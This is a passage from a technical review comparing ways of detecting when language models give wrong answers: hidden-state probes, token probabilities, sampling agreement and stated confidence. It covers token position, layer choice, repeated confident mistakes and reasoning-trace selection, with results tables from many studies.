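| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
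| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Probes usually do better reading the exact answer than the last token, but the gain varies a lot. On Math it was 0.13 to 0.18 across the four models. On the three sets that mostly test recall (TriviaQA, HotpotQA without supporting documents, and film casts), the change ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.14. Only Mistral 7B Instruct gained about 0.1 on all three. Llama 3 8B Instruct gained just 0.02 on TriviaQA.

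Token position also matters for error-detection scores that need no training. When Orgad and colleagues computed the lowest logit over the exact answer alone, its performance for Mistral on TriviaQA rose from 0.63 to 0.75, a bigger gain than a probe on the last token would have given. An exact-answer version of P(True) improved performance from 0.66 to 0.74 for the same model and dataset, but made no difference for Llama.

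Orgad and colleagues' probe beats every baseline on the three datasets above, but their fuller results include some ties and losses, despite their claim that it wins across the board. On TriviaQA with the base version of Mistral, the lowest token probability in the exact answer, one of the baselines, scored 0.85 and the probe 0.84. With base Llama, both scored 0.82. Instruction tuning lowered this baseline's score to 0.74 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, while the probe's stayed about the same, so the probe led it on TriviaQA only after instruction tuning. On HotpotQA and film casts, the probe was already 0.02 to 0.06 ahead for the base models.

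Part of this gain may come from how Orgad and colleagues located the answers. On open questions, a text search found the right answers and a helper model found most of the wrong ones, and the two methods could end answers at different points. If the reference answer is "Hartford", the search stops there, but the helper might copy out "New Haven, Connecticut" as the wrong answer, which ends in the state's name. A probe could then score well partly by detecting where the span ends. Orgad and colleagues say they mixed the methods for efficiency and that a model could extract every answer. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA responses, each model extracted its own answers successfully 95% to 99% of the time. The difference in methods probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because reading the exact answer still gained 0.07 to 0.32 on Winobias. Each sentence there has only two possible answers, so the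 same rules should find right and wrong ones.

### How the signal changes as the model writes

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes at every layer and at successive tokens from the end of the question to the end of the response. AUROC was high right after the prompt, fell as the model began its response, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again near the end of the response but stayed below that peak. They found this pattern in nearly all of their datasets and models.

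They take the early signal to reflect whether the model can answer this kind of question at all, since there is no answer to judge yet. The signal at the exact answer can also reflect which answer the model gave. This would explain why the probe did better at the end of the question than at the last token for Mistral on TriviaQA (0.76 against 0.71), since the last token comes after text that may have little to do with the question.

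Probes did about as well reading the token just after the answer as reading the answer's last token. They did worse reading the answer's first token or the token before the answer. This makes sense for an answer of several tokens, since the hidden state at the first token was computed before the rest of the answer existed.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven positions in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B, which write a trace before answering. The positions included the first and last answer tokens, the average over all answer tokens, and the tokens around the stated confidence score. The best choice was the last token before the answer. It was the only position that was stable across models, datasets and sampling temperatures, and it was always close to the best. Unlike the end of the question, this token comes after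 the whole trace, when the model has usually settled on an answer, so its hidden state can already contain information about that answer.

### Finding the right token in practice

A deployed system has no reference answer to help it locate the exact answer tokens, so it must run a helper model on each response to find them. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls the need for a reference answer a chicken-and-egg problem and objects to the extra computation a helper model requires. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, since the helper model needs no reference answer, but the helper model does add computation.

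They instead cut the response after its first sentence and use the hidden state at that sentence's last token. They argue that the end of a long response is noisy because models repeat themselves, drift off the subject or contradict what they wrote earlier. In their experiments on question answering and summarization, probes on the first sentence consistently did better than probes on the end of the response. Cutting the text there also improved all the other detection methods they tried. The rule probably works best for models that answer first and elaborate later. It would be a poor fit for a response that starts with several sentences of reasoning.

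A detector can also read the question alone, though it is then somewhat less accurate. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared larger detectors trained on hidden states from the question alone with ones trained on hidden states from the question and the answer, for three models on four datasets. Adding the answer raised AUROC in all twelve cases, by 1 to 7 points and by 4.4 on average. They also tested their detector on partial answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that often take several steps. AUROC rose steadily as the detector read more of the answer, and was 4.9 points higher with the full answer than with its first 5%.

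### The middle layers, roughly

Most studies find that the best layer is between the middle and the end of the network, but they disagree on where. Xi and colleagues trained probes at every layer on about 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They found that even the early layers predicted correctness better than chance, and that ranking and calibration were both best on a broad plateau at roughly 60% to 65% of the network's depth. On datasets other than TriviaQA, probes near the output did worse.

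Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put the peak later, at 70% to 85% of the way through the model. They trained linear probes on the last token of reasoning traces for maths problems, using nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. However, the layer they picked for each model, the one with the best score, fell in that range for only three of the nine.

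| Study | Model | Questions | Best layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Factual | 21 to 27 of 40 | 53% to 68% |
| Xi and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B | Factual | 20 to 24 of 34 | 59% to 71% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Factual | About 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Factual | About 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | Factual | About 28 of 35 | 80% |
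| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 16 of 28 | 57% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 64 of 80 | 80% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini | Maths | 8 of 32 | 25% |

Some of this spread is probably noise. Yuan and colleagues chose each layer using only 100 problems, and when probe performance is nearly flat across layers, a few problems can move the peak a long way. So a fixed rule such as "two thirds of the way through" is a reasonable starting point for a new model, though a small sweep of layers on validation data is better.

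There are two main explanations for why the last layers do worse. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that these layers prepare the choice of the next token and drop information about the model's own uncertainty because that choice doesn't need it. Wang, Cao and colleagues suggest that the middle layers capture abstract meaning and that surface details of the wording come back near the output. They report some empirical evidence for this, while Bhatnagar and colleagues infer their explanation from the drop in AUROC itself.

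Wang, Cao and colleagues also propose a way to choose the layer without training a probe at each one. They estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its hidden states vary across questions. For each hidden state, they find the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours among the other questions. In $d$ dimensions, the ratio of the two follows

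$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-d}$$

In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than 1.5 times as far away as its nearest in 44% of cases. In ten dimensions this happens in less than 2% of cases, because nearly all the close neighbours are at similar distances. Fitting the dimension $d$ to the observed distance ratios gives the estimate.

They found that this number tends to peak in the middle layers and often reaches a second, higher peak near the output. Their rule picks the layer at the first peak, ignoring early bumps that the curve soon rises above. They report that this rule consistently picked the best layer or one close to it, and that simpler rules, including picking the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension, did not.

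Whether a probe reads a layer's full output or only the part added by its feed-forward network (one of the layer's two main components) seems to matter very little. Averaged over four datasets, Xi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.848 with the full output and 0.849 with the feed-forward part on Qwen3-14B. Orgad and colleagues also found no significant difference in preliminary tests.

### Using many tokens or many layers

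Instead of choosing one token, a probe can combine several. The simplest way is to average their hidden states, but this mixes in states that the model computed before it had reached the answer. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily. It gives each token $t$ a score $s_t$, computed from its hidden state $h_t$, and combines the states as

$$u = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

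A classifier then uses $u$ in place of a single hidden state.

On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that reading the last token beat taking the average or maximum over tokens by 1.1 to 2.3 points of AUROC. A small transformer with attention weights gained only another 0.8 points, though it had at least 4 million parameters and a linear probe on the same model would have 3,585.

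*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports that attention probes have a clearer advantage over linear ones before the model has generated an answer. This is plausible, because no single token of a question contains the answer, and the relevant information may be spread over names and dates. The paper also compared five depths, and the middle layer usually performed best. In one setting the AUROC was 0.75 at the first layer, 0.85 at the middle one and 0.80 at the last.

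Yuan and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over the steps of a reasoning trace. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average score had an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.800 for the last token of the trace and 0.787 for the first step alone. With only 89 traces, these differences are too small to rank the methods, and the 95% interval for the first step ran from 0.634 to 0.840.

A detector can also read all the layers at once, which removes the need to choose one. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) treats the hidden states from successive layers as a sequence, shrinks each one, and feeds them to a small transformer that learns which layers to weight. This requires a larger input and more parameters to fit, which is a drawback when there are only a few hundred labelled answers.

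### Long answers with several claims

The term "exact answer token" implies that a response has one answer. A paragraph about a person's life might contain ten claims, nine of them right, and a single score for the paragraph can't show which one is wrong. Orgad and colleagues left open-ended tasks to later work, but suggested that a probe could use the most meaningful names and terms in a summary.

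*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) instead gives every token its own probability of being part of a false statement. This avoids having to find the answer first, but someone has to label the training data token by token, which is much more work than marking whole answers right or wrong. Its default layer is 95% of the way through the network, later than nearly all the peaks in the table above. The paper cites earlier research on medium-to-high layers to justify this choice, but that research doesn't obviously support going so close to the output. There is much less evidence on long answers than on short ones, and the results for exact answer tokens may not carry over to long answers.

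### Choosing the layer on the test questions

A researcher who trains a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best test score will overstate how good that probe is. Suppose every probe has a true AUROC of 0.75. On a test set of 200 questions, half of them answered correctly, the measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.034. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 measured AUROCs would average about 0.82.

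Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors overlap. If the 32 layers behave like eight independent ones, the best layer would score about 0.80. With 10,000 test questions, the bias from choosing the best layer on those questions is at most about 0.01. Trying several tokens at each layer or several classifier settings increases the bias. Orgad and colleagues avoided it by choosing the layer on separate validation questions and using the test questions once.

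A probe's score on the problems used to choose its layer can be much higher than its score on new problems. Yuan and colleagues chose layers by cross-validation, repeatedly training on 80 of 100 problems and testing on the other 20. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer had an AUROC of 0.918 in cross-validation but only 0.724 on 200 new problems. Scores for other models changed less, and three of them were higher on the new problems. The paper gives only the cross-validated score for four of the nine models, including the 72-billion-parameter model, whose 0.977 is the highest in the study.

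Bhatnagar and colleagues' main results use the best layer for each combination of model, dataset and method, and their paper describes no validation set for choosing it. For Qwen2.5-7B on WebQuestions, the reported 0.877 matches the highest point on their curve across layers. The resulting inflation is probably small because their datasets are large, but it favours the probe over semantic entropy, which has no layer to choose. They used layer 19 for all their tests on unfamiliar datasets, because tuning the layer on the target dataset would have meant it was no longer unfamiliar.

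Xi and colleagues first chose probe settings partly with validation questions from two of the datasets meant to test transfer. In the revised version of their paper, they used only TriviaQA validation questions. The Qwen probe stayed the same, but the Ministral probe moved from layer 21 to layer 20 with a different strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights). Its ECE on EntityQuestions, one of the two datasets dropped from selection, rose from 0.024 to 0.043.

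Among 40 Qwen probe settings that scored almost the same on TriviaQA validation data, the worst had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions, compared with 0.014 for the selected setting. Both are far below the 0.529 for verbalized confidence, so the probe is better calibrated there with any of these settings, though its exact calibration error on a new dataset depends on which one is used.

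## Mistakes repeated in every sample, and mistakes that probes miss

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question ten times, agreement is 1.0 and semantic entropy is 0. A repeated right answer gets the same scores, because both depend only on how the answers compare with one another. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model keeps giving the same answer. Among questions where every sample agrees, agreement therefore has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for predicting mistakes.

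Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, prove a more general result for models that read numbers off charts. Write $e$ for the model's error, a function that turns the true answer $a$ into the answer the model gives. Write $\varphi$ for the effect that some change to the chart ought to have on the answer. If the model makes the same error on both versions of the chart, the change fails to expose it exactly when

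$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a))$$

Redrawing the chart in new colours should leave the answer alone, so $\varphi$ does nothing and the equation holds for every possible error.

For example, suppose a model reads every bar at half its true height, so it reports 50 for a bar of 100. Changing the colours doesn't expose the mistake, because the model reports 50 again. Doubling the data doesn't expose it either, because the reading doubles to 100, and a correct reading would also double. Adding 100 to the bar exposes it, because the reading should rise by 100, to 150, but the model reports half of 200, which is 100.

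This kind of test requires a change whose effect on the right answer is known in advance. Such a change is easy to find for a chart but hard to find for a question about who won a boxing match. For most questions, detecting a repeated mistake requires a signal that doesn't come from comparing answers.

### Sorting mistakes by how often they recur

Orgad and colleagues sorted mistakes on TriviaQA into types by sampling 30 answers to each question at temperature 1. They counted how many different answers appeared, how often the right one appeared, and how often the most common wrong one appeared. These types cover 96% of Mistral 7B Instruct's errors. The researchers then trained one probe per type to distinguish it from all the others, using hidden states from the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

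| Type | Rule, out of 30 samples | Highest possible agreement | AUROC for naming the type, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Declines in at least half | 1.0 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Consistently correct | Right in at least half | 1.0 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | Same wrong answer in at least half | 1.0 | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Two competing answers | Right answer and a wrong one at least 5 times each, with counts no more than 5 apart | 0.57 | 0.61 to 0.68 |
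| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.67 | 0.84 to 0.90 |

The agreement column follows from the rules. For example, if 30 samples contain at least 11 different answers, no single answer can appear more than 20 times.

The last column measures how well a probe classifies mistakes by type, not how well it detects them. A probe could confuse "consistently incorrect" with "two competing answers", score poorly here, and still mark both as wrong. So the 0.59 to 0.67 is only weak evidence that probes struggle with repeated mistakes. The "consistently incorrect" type also includes wrong answers that appear in only 15 of 30 samples, and an agreement of 0.5 would already be a reason to doubt the answer.

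In the 99-question trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three further samples contained the same mistake for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. One of these repeated mistakes was about a boxer and another was about the origin of ambulances.

Because the counts are so small, a 95% interval for the true share runs from about 14% to 79% for four out of nine, and from 3% to 65% for two out of eight. Three extra samples are also a weak test of whether a mistake repeats, and some of these mistakes might have varied across thirty.

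Stated confidence, which beat agreement on these questions, must have caught most of DeepSeek's repeated mistakes. Its AUROC of 0.956 means that wrong answers ranked below 95.6% of right ones on average. Even if the five other mistakes ranked below every right answer, the four repeated ones would have to rank below about 90% of right answers on average. The same calculation for Sonnet's two repeated mistakes gives at least 75%. Agreement scored all six the same as its highest-ranked right answers. Stated confidence may catch repeated mistakes only in strong models, since the small Qwen2.5 models in the audit gave much less useful confidence numbers.

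### Certain mistakes on questions the model can answer

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it normally gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, put a short text before each one, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the cases where the model then answered wrongly.

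One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, how far that probability exceeded the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still classed as certain.

These cases recurred across introductory texts more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, using first-token probability, the certain mistakes under two different introductory texts overlapped by 27% (shared cases as a share of all cases), compared with less than 4% for random sets of mistakes of the same size. However, the researchers chose texts that provoke mistakes, and one of them contains deliberate spelling errors, so the 10% to 40% is weak evidence about ordinary use.

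*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, tests whether the model has the right answer available in these cases. The researchers altered the model's hidden states as it wrote to push it towards correct answers. This technique, called steering, removed up to 22% of the mistakes on questions the model could answer and less than 8% of those on questions it couldn't. They also report that a probe trained on mistakes the model made with certainty beat general-purpose methods for reducing errors by only 1% to 5%. If the hidden states contain the right answer, a probe could plausibly use it to detect the mistake, but they may hold no trace of it when the model has simply learned a falsehood.

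### Agreement crossed with token probability

Token probabilities can catch some repeated mistakes that agreement between samples misses. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts mistakes by both the agreement between samples and the probability of the answer's tokens.

| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: a different confident answer each time. Sampling can flag it | Entrenched: the same confident answer every time. Neither score can flag it |
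| Low token probability | Confabulation: a different unlikely answer each time. Both scores can flag it | Knotted: the same unlikely answer every time. Token probability can flag it |

"Confident" here refers to token probability, not the confidence a model states. For entrenched mistakes, Chauhan recommends asking a different model to judge the answer, preferably one from another company, because related models may share the misconception.

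Chauhan tested the scheme on Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, predicting that PopQA questions about famous subjects would land in the entrenched cell and questions about obscure ones in the confabulation cell. Between 53% and 87% of the questions about famous subjects landed where predicted, as did 38% to 50% of those about obscure ones. But the famous, middling and obscure groups together contain 499 of the 500 questions, so these shares must include questions the models answered correctly. A right answer about a famous subject is also consistent and probable, which would put it in the same cell as an entrenched mistake, so the test shows little about mistakes on famous subjects.

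The obscure subjects are more informative, because models get most of them wrong. About 30% of them were in the entrenched cell for GPT-4o and Gemini. Chauhan's explanation is that PopQA asks the same kind of question about many people, and a model that doesn't know someone's occupation may give a common one, such as "politician", every time.

### Financial questions on which eight samples agree

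*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested probes on the answers for which agreement across samples is useless. It used about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which financial analysts wrote about company filings, and 1,138 shorter, simpler questions from TAT-QA. For each FinQA question, the model reads an excerpt and a table, finds one to three figures among many, and computes something from them, such as a growth rate.

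Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered each question once by always picking the most probable token, then eight more times by random sampling. The first answer counted as confident if all eight samples matched it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Confident mistakes made up 19% of all of Qwen's answers, 14% of Gemma's and 5% of Llama's. Llama's share is low mainly because only 36% of its answers were confident, compared with 82% of Qwen's.

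Wang used a linear probe on the average hidden state over the whole written solution, at a layer fixed in advance two thirds of the way through the network. Wang compared it with scores from the model's output that take little compute: three based on token probabilities, P(True), and a classifier trained on those four scores. The table gives AUROC among unanimous answers only.

| Model and questions | Wrong answers | Best single output score | Output scores combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
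|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FinQA | 329 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FinQA | 861 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-8B, TAT-QA | 74 | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAT-QA | 44 | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TAT-QA | 72 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

Across both sets, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.77, while the best single output scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.63. On FinQA, the probes led by 0.13 to 0.15, well above noise for all three models. TAT-QA had too few unanimous mistakes to establish a lead, and the intervals for the difference include zero for two of the three models.

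Chance is a misleading baseline for these numbers, because a probe that Wang trained on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights still reached 0.625 by using surface features of the text. The comparison is rough, since that control used 800 questions and wasn't limited to unanimous answers. It suggests that the output scores are about as good as a probe on an untrained model, and that the probe on the trained model gains perhaps 0.08 to 0.14 on FinQA from what the model has learned.

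The probe that read only the prompt did nearly as well as the one that read the answer. Reading the answer added about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and nothing measurable for Llama. So the probe that read the answer probably works mostly by recognizing questions the model tends to get wrong, and only partly by detecting the mistake itself.

Wang also sorted the unanimous FinQA mistakes by comparing each model's working with the official solution. In computation errors, 38% to 53% of the total, the model had all the right figures but combined them wrongly. In selection errors, 27% to 38%, its working lacked at least one figure it needed. In sign errors, 11% to 12%, only the sign was wrong. The probe's lead over the combined output scores was largest for computation errors (0.70 to 0.74, against 0.50 to 0.56) and sign errors (0.74 to 0.81, against 0.47 to 0.61), and smaller for selection errors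 (0.66 to 0.76, against 0.57 to 0.69).

The probe still misses most of these mistakes when a reviewer can check a fifth of the answers. On FinQA, checking the answers that the probe ranks as most likely to be wrong catches 40% of Qwen's unanimous mistakes, compared with 23% when P(True) is used for the ranking. For Llama, the figures are 26% and 7%.

Hidden-state detectors have a similar advantage on medical images. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), a detector that used hidden states beat methods without access to them by an average of 19.5 points of AUROC over five models. For LLaVA-v1.6-7B, the hidden-state detector scored 0.80 and the other methods 0.46 to 0.56. The paper attributes the gap to confident mistakes that stay the same across samples and don't lower the token probabilities.

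Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic about internal signals, arguing in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect* that existing methods with access to a model's internals fail on "stubborn" mistakes. Their proposed fix includes a measure of how early the model's layers settle on an answer. They may disagree with Wang less than it seems, because methods with internal access often include token probabilities, which also did badly in Wang's test.

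*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) suggests another signal, how sensitive the model's gradients are to small disturbances. The model was as confident in its stubborn mistakes as in true knowledge, but the training loss curved about 2.5 times as sharply around the mistakes.

### Questions that have no answer

Almost every signal that Chauhan tried failed on unanswerable questions. On 500 of them from the SelfAware set, the three models produced a confident fabrication 88% to 93% of the time. The best sampling scores had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.59, and the best token-probability scores had one of 0.48 to 0.51. The AUROC of GPT-4o's P(True) fell from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331, so P(True) tended to be higher for fabrications than for acceptable responses.

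A probe on Llama's last layer, trained on trivia, scored 0.72 on trivia and 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. On the unanswerable questions, probes on earlier layers scored 0.63 at layer 8, 0.47 at layer 16 and 0.61 at layer 24. Only layer 8 stays above chance after correcting for testing four layers. These estimates are noisy because Llama gave 36 acceptable responses, and the probe had never seen an unanswerable question in training. Probes trained on a mix of questions might do better.

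### Detecting an error without predicting the failure

A probe can detect an error almost perfectly and still give no information about the final answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. They planted a wrong result in an earlier step, such as a number off by one or a number ten times too large, and let the model continue from there. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one with its reasoning mode on.

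A linear probe separated problems with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.997. It also detected kinds of error absent from its training data, with an AUROC of at least 0.91. But among the problems with a planted error, the same probe was about at chance (0.47 to 0.53) when predicting whether the error turned a right final answer into a wrong one. Stated confidence didn't help, because it collapsed to two extreme values and the error rate was about the same at each.

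The test design probably explains part of this result. The probe learned to detect planted errors, and every problem in the second comparison had one, so there was little reason for its scores to vary with the outcome. A probe trained directly on final answers might do better. The standard models also solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the planted errors lowered that by 8 points at most, so there were few cases where an error turned a right answer into a wrong one. A model's own mistakes may also look different inside the network from a wrong number that someone else inserted.

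A further experiment suggests that the planted error often didn't cause the failure. When Goel and colleagues had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe's alarm rate fell from 96-100% to 32-39%, but the repair introduced about as many wrong answers as it corrected. So a high AUROC on planted errors is poor evidence that a probe can predict a model's own mistakes.

### Mistakes that sampling catches and probes miss

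The evidence for the opposite case, mistakes that sampling catches and probes miss, is only indirect. Direct evidence would be a count of the wrong answers that sampling flagged and the probe did not. Wang's results come closest. Across all FinQA answers, agreement among eight samples had an AUROC of 0.820 for Llama, compared with 0.764 for the probe. The probe did better for Gemma (0.776 to 0.724) and much better for Qwen (0.786 to 0.651). On TAT-QA, agreement did better for both Llama and Gemma.

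Llama gave the same answer in every sample much less often than the other models did, so agreement across samples missed fewer of its mistakes. The rank correlation between the probe's score and agreement was only 0.28 to 0.48 on FinQA, so the two signals often differ on which answers are most doubtful.

On the TAT-QA answers where Gemma's samples disagreed, the probe scored 0.54, barely above chance. Sampling marks all of these answers as doubtful, so it probably flags some mistakes that the probe misses. Likely candidates are slips, where a model can solve a problem but gets it wrong on one attempt. Fresh attempts would reveal a slip, but a probe that mostly recognizes difficult questions would have little information for detecting one.

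Unless marked otherwise, the figures below are AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones. "No evidence found" means that no published test of that combination turned up.

| Type of mistake | Sampling consistency | Token probability or P(True) | Verbalized confidence | Probe | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer in every sample | 0.5, cannot flag it | 0.55 to 0.63 | Ranked six trivia mistakes well below most right answers | 0.68 to 0.77 | Wang; Meyer and colleagues |
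| Certain mistake on a question the model can answer | Misses 10% to 40% | Misses 10% to 40% | No evidence found | Small gain when trained on such mistakes | Simhi and colleagues |
| Two competing answers | Flags it, agreement at most 0.57 | No evidence found | No evidence found | Names the type at 0.61 to 0.68, detection not measured | Orgad and colleagues |
| Many different answers | Flags it, agreement at most 0.67 | Should flag it if the tokens are also improbable | No evidence found | Names the type at 0.84 to 0.90, detection not measured | Orgad and colleagues; Chauhan |
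| Fabricated answer to an unanswerable question | 0.50 to 0.59 | 0.48 to 0.51 | No evidence found | 0.43 to 0.63, depending on the layer | Chauhan |
| Planted error that spoils the final answer | No evidence found | 0.41 to 0.62 | Same error rate at high and low confidence | 0.47 to 0.53 | Goel and colleagues |

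## Reasoning traces: probes against majority voting

A model that reasons step by step can write many traces for one problem, and only some of them may end in the right answer. A probe on these traces can be used for detection, which means predicting whether a particular trace ends in a wrong answer, or for selection, which means choosing which trace to take the answer from. Majority voting also does selection, without any training. Probes are usually good at detection, but at selection they often do no better than majority voting and sometimes do much worse.

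### Detecting a trace that ends wrong

Yuan and colleagues compared six scores for solutions that Qwen2.5-3B wrote to MATH problems. They trained their probe on one solution to each of 100 problems. CCS in the table is a probe trained on hidden states without correctness labels.

| Score | AUROC | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.953 | One pass over the finished trace |
| Sampling consistency, five samples | 0.823 | Five generations |
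| P(True) | 0.721 | One query |
| CCS | 0.718 | One pass over the finished trace |
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | None |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.674 | One query |

One problem was to find how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model correctly calculated 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe estimated a 0.93 probability of error. The model's average confidence was 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. For 65% of the wrong solutions, the model stated a confidence of at least 4 while the probe estimated a probability of error above 0.5.

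The paper's other figures cast some doubt on the 0.953. The comparison table presents it as a result on 200 problems, but it is identical to the probe's cross-validated score on the 100 training problems, a score also used to choose the layer. A second table supports it, with 0.956 on 200 separate problems. But the probe's AUROC was only 0.800 on the 89 traces mentioned earlier, which also came from the 3B model. Noise is unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error of an AUROC near 0.80 is about 0.05 with 89 traces, which puts the two figures about three standard errors apart. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If 0.80 is closer to the truth, the probe is about level with sampling consistency, though still ahead of P(True) and verbalized confidence.

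The comparison also covers only the 3B model, which scored highest of the five models scored on new problems. The other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and the 0.85 was for a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

Yuan and colleagues checked whether the text alone predicts the errors. They trained a word-count classifier on the first step of each solution, and it scored 0.590, compared with 0.787 for a probe at the same point. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger text baseline, with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. The text classifier used eleven features of the whole trace, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and where the final answer appears. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, compared with 0.81 for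 the probe at both sizes. So the finished text of a long trace contains much of the information that the probe uses.

Xi and colleagues tested error detection on factual questions, again with reasoning models (Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B). They evaluated their TriviaQA-trained probe on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets, with ten traces per question. The probe beat verbalized confidence on ECE, AUROC and Brier score for both models on all four datasets. Its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower. On TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.948 for Qwen and 0.919 for Ministral, compared with 0.825 and 0.669 for verbalized confidence.

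Verbalized confidence is sometimes a weak baseline. Qwen answered 7% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.661. The probe reduced the ECE to 0.075, but its Brier score was 0.076, worse than the 0.061 from always guessing the model's average accuracy. For Ministral, the Brier scores were 0.116 for the probe and 0.059 for the constant guess. On questions this hard, the probe is much less overconfident than the model, but it adds almost nothing to knowing that the model is usually wrong.

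The TriviaQA probe also did worse on calibration when Xi and colleagues applied it to Qwen's solutions to maths problems, 94% of which were right. It still ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.638 for verbalized confidence. But its ECE was 0.398, compared with 0.045 for verbalized confidence, which is high for nearly everything.

Repeated mistakes remain a weak point for probes. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. Where the model usually chose the same wrong option in every order, the probe's average score was 0.67 and the average verbalized confidence was 0.89. They conclude that the probe doesn't detect confident misconceptions. Both scores are far too high as probabilities that the answer is right. But where the model chose the same right option in every order, the probe averaged 0.91 and verbalized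 confidence 0.94, so the probe separates the two groups much better.

### Choosing among several traces

Yuan and colleagues then sampled several traces for each problem and used their probe to select the one with the lowest predicted chance of an error. The table gives the share of problems answered correctly. The last column counts a problem as solved if any trace was right, which is the most any selection method could achieve.

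| Model | Traces | Random pick | Majority vote | Probe's pick | Any trace right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 59% | 63% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 60% | 67% | 63% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 56% | 75% | 62% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 70% | 76% | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 72% | 75% | 70% | 91% |

Picking a trace at random should be equally accurate however many traces there are, but its accuracy on the 3B model varied between 56% and 60%, so differences of a few points in this table are probably noise. The 13-point gap between majority voting and the probe on the 3B model is too large to be noise, though the 5-point gap on the 7B model could be.

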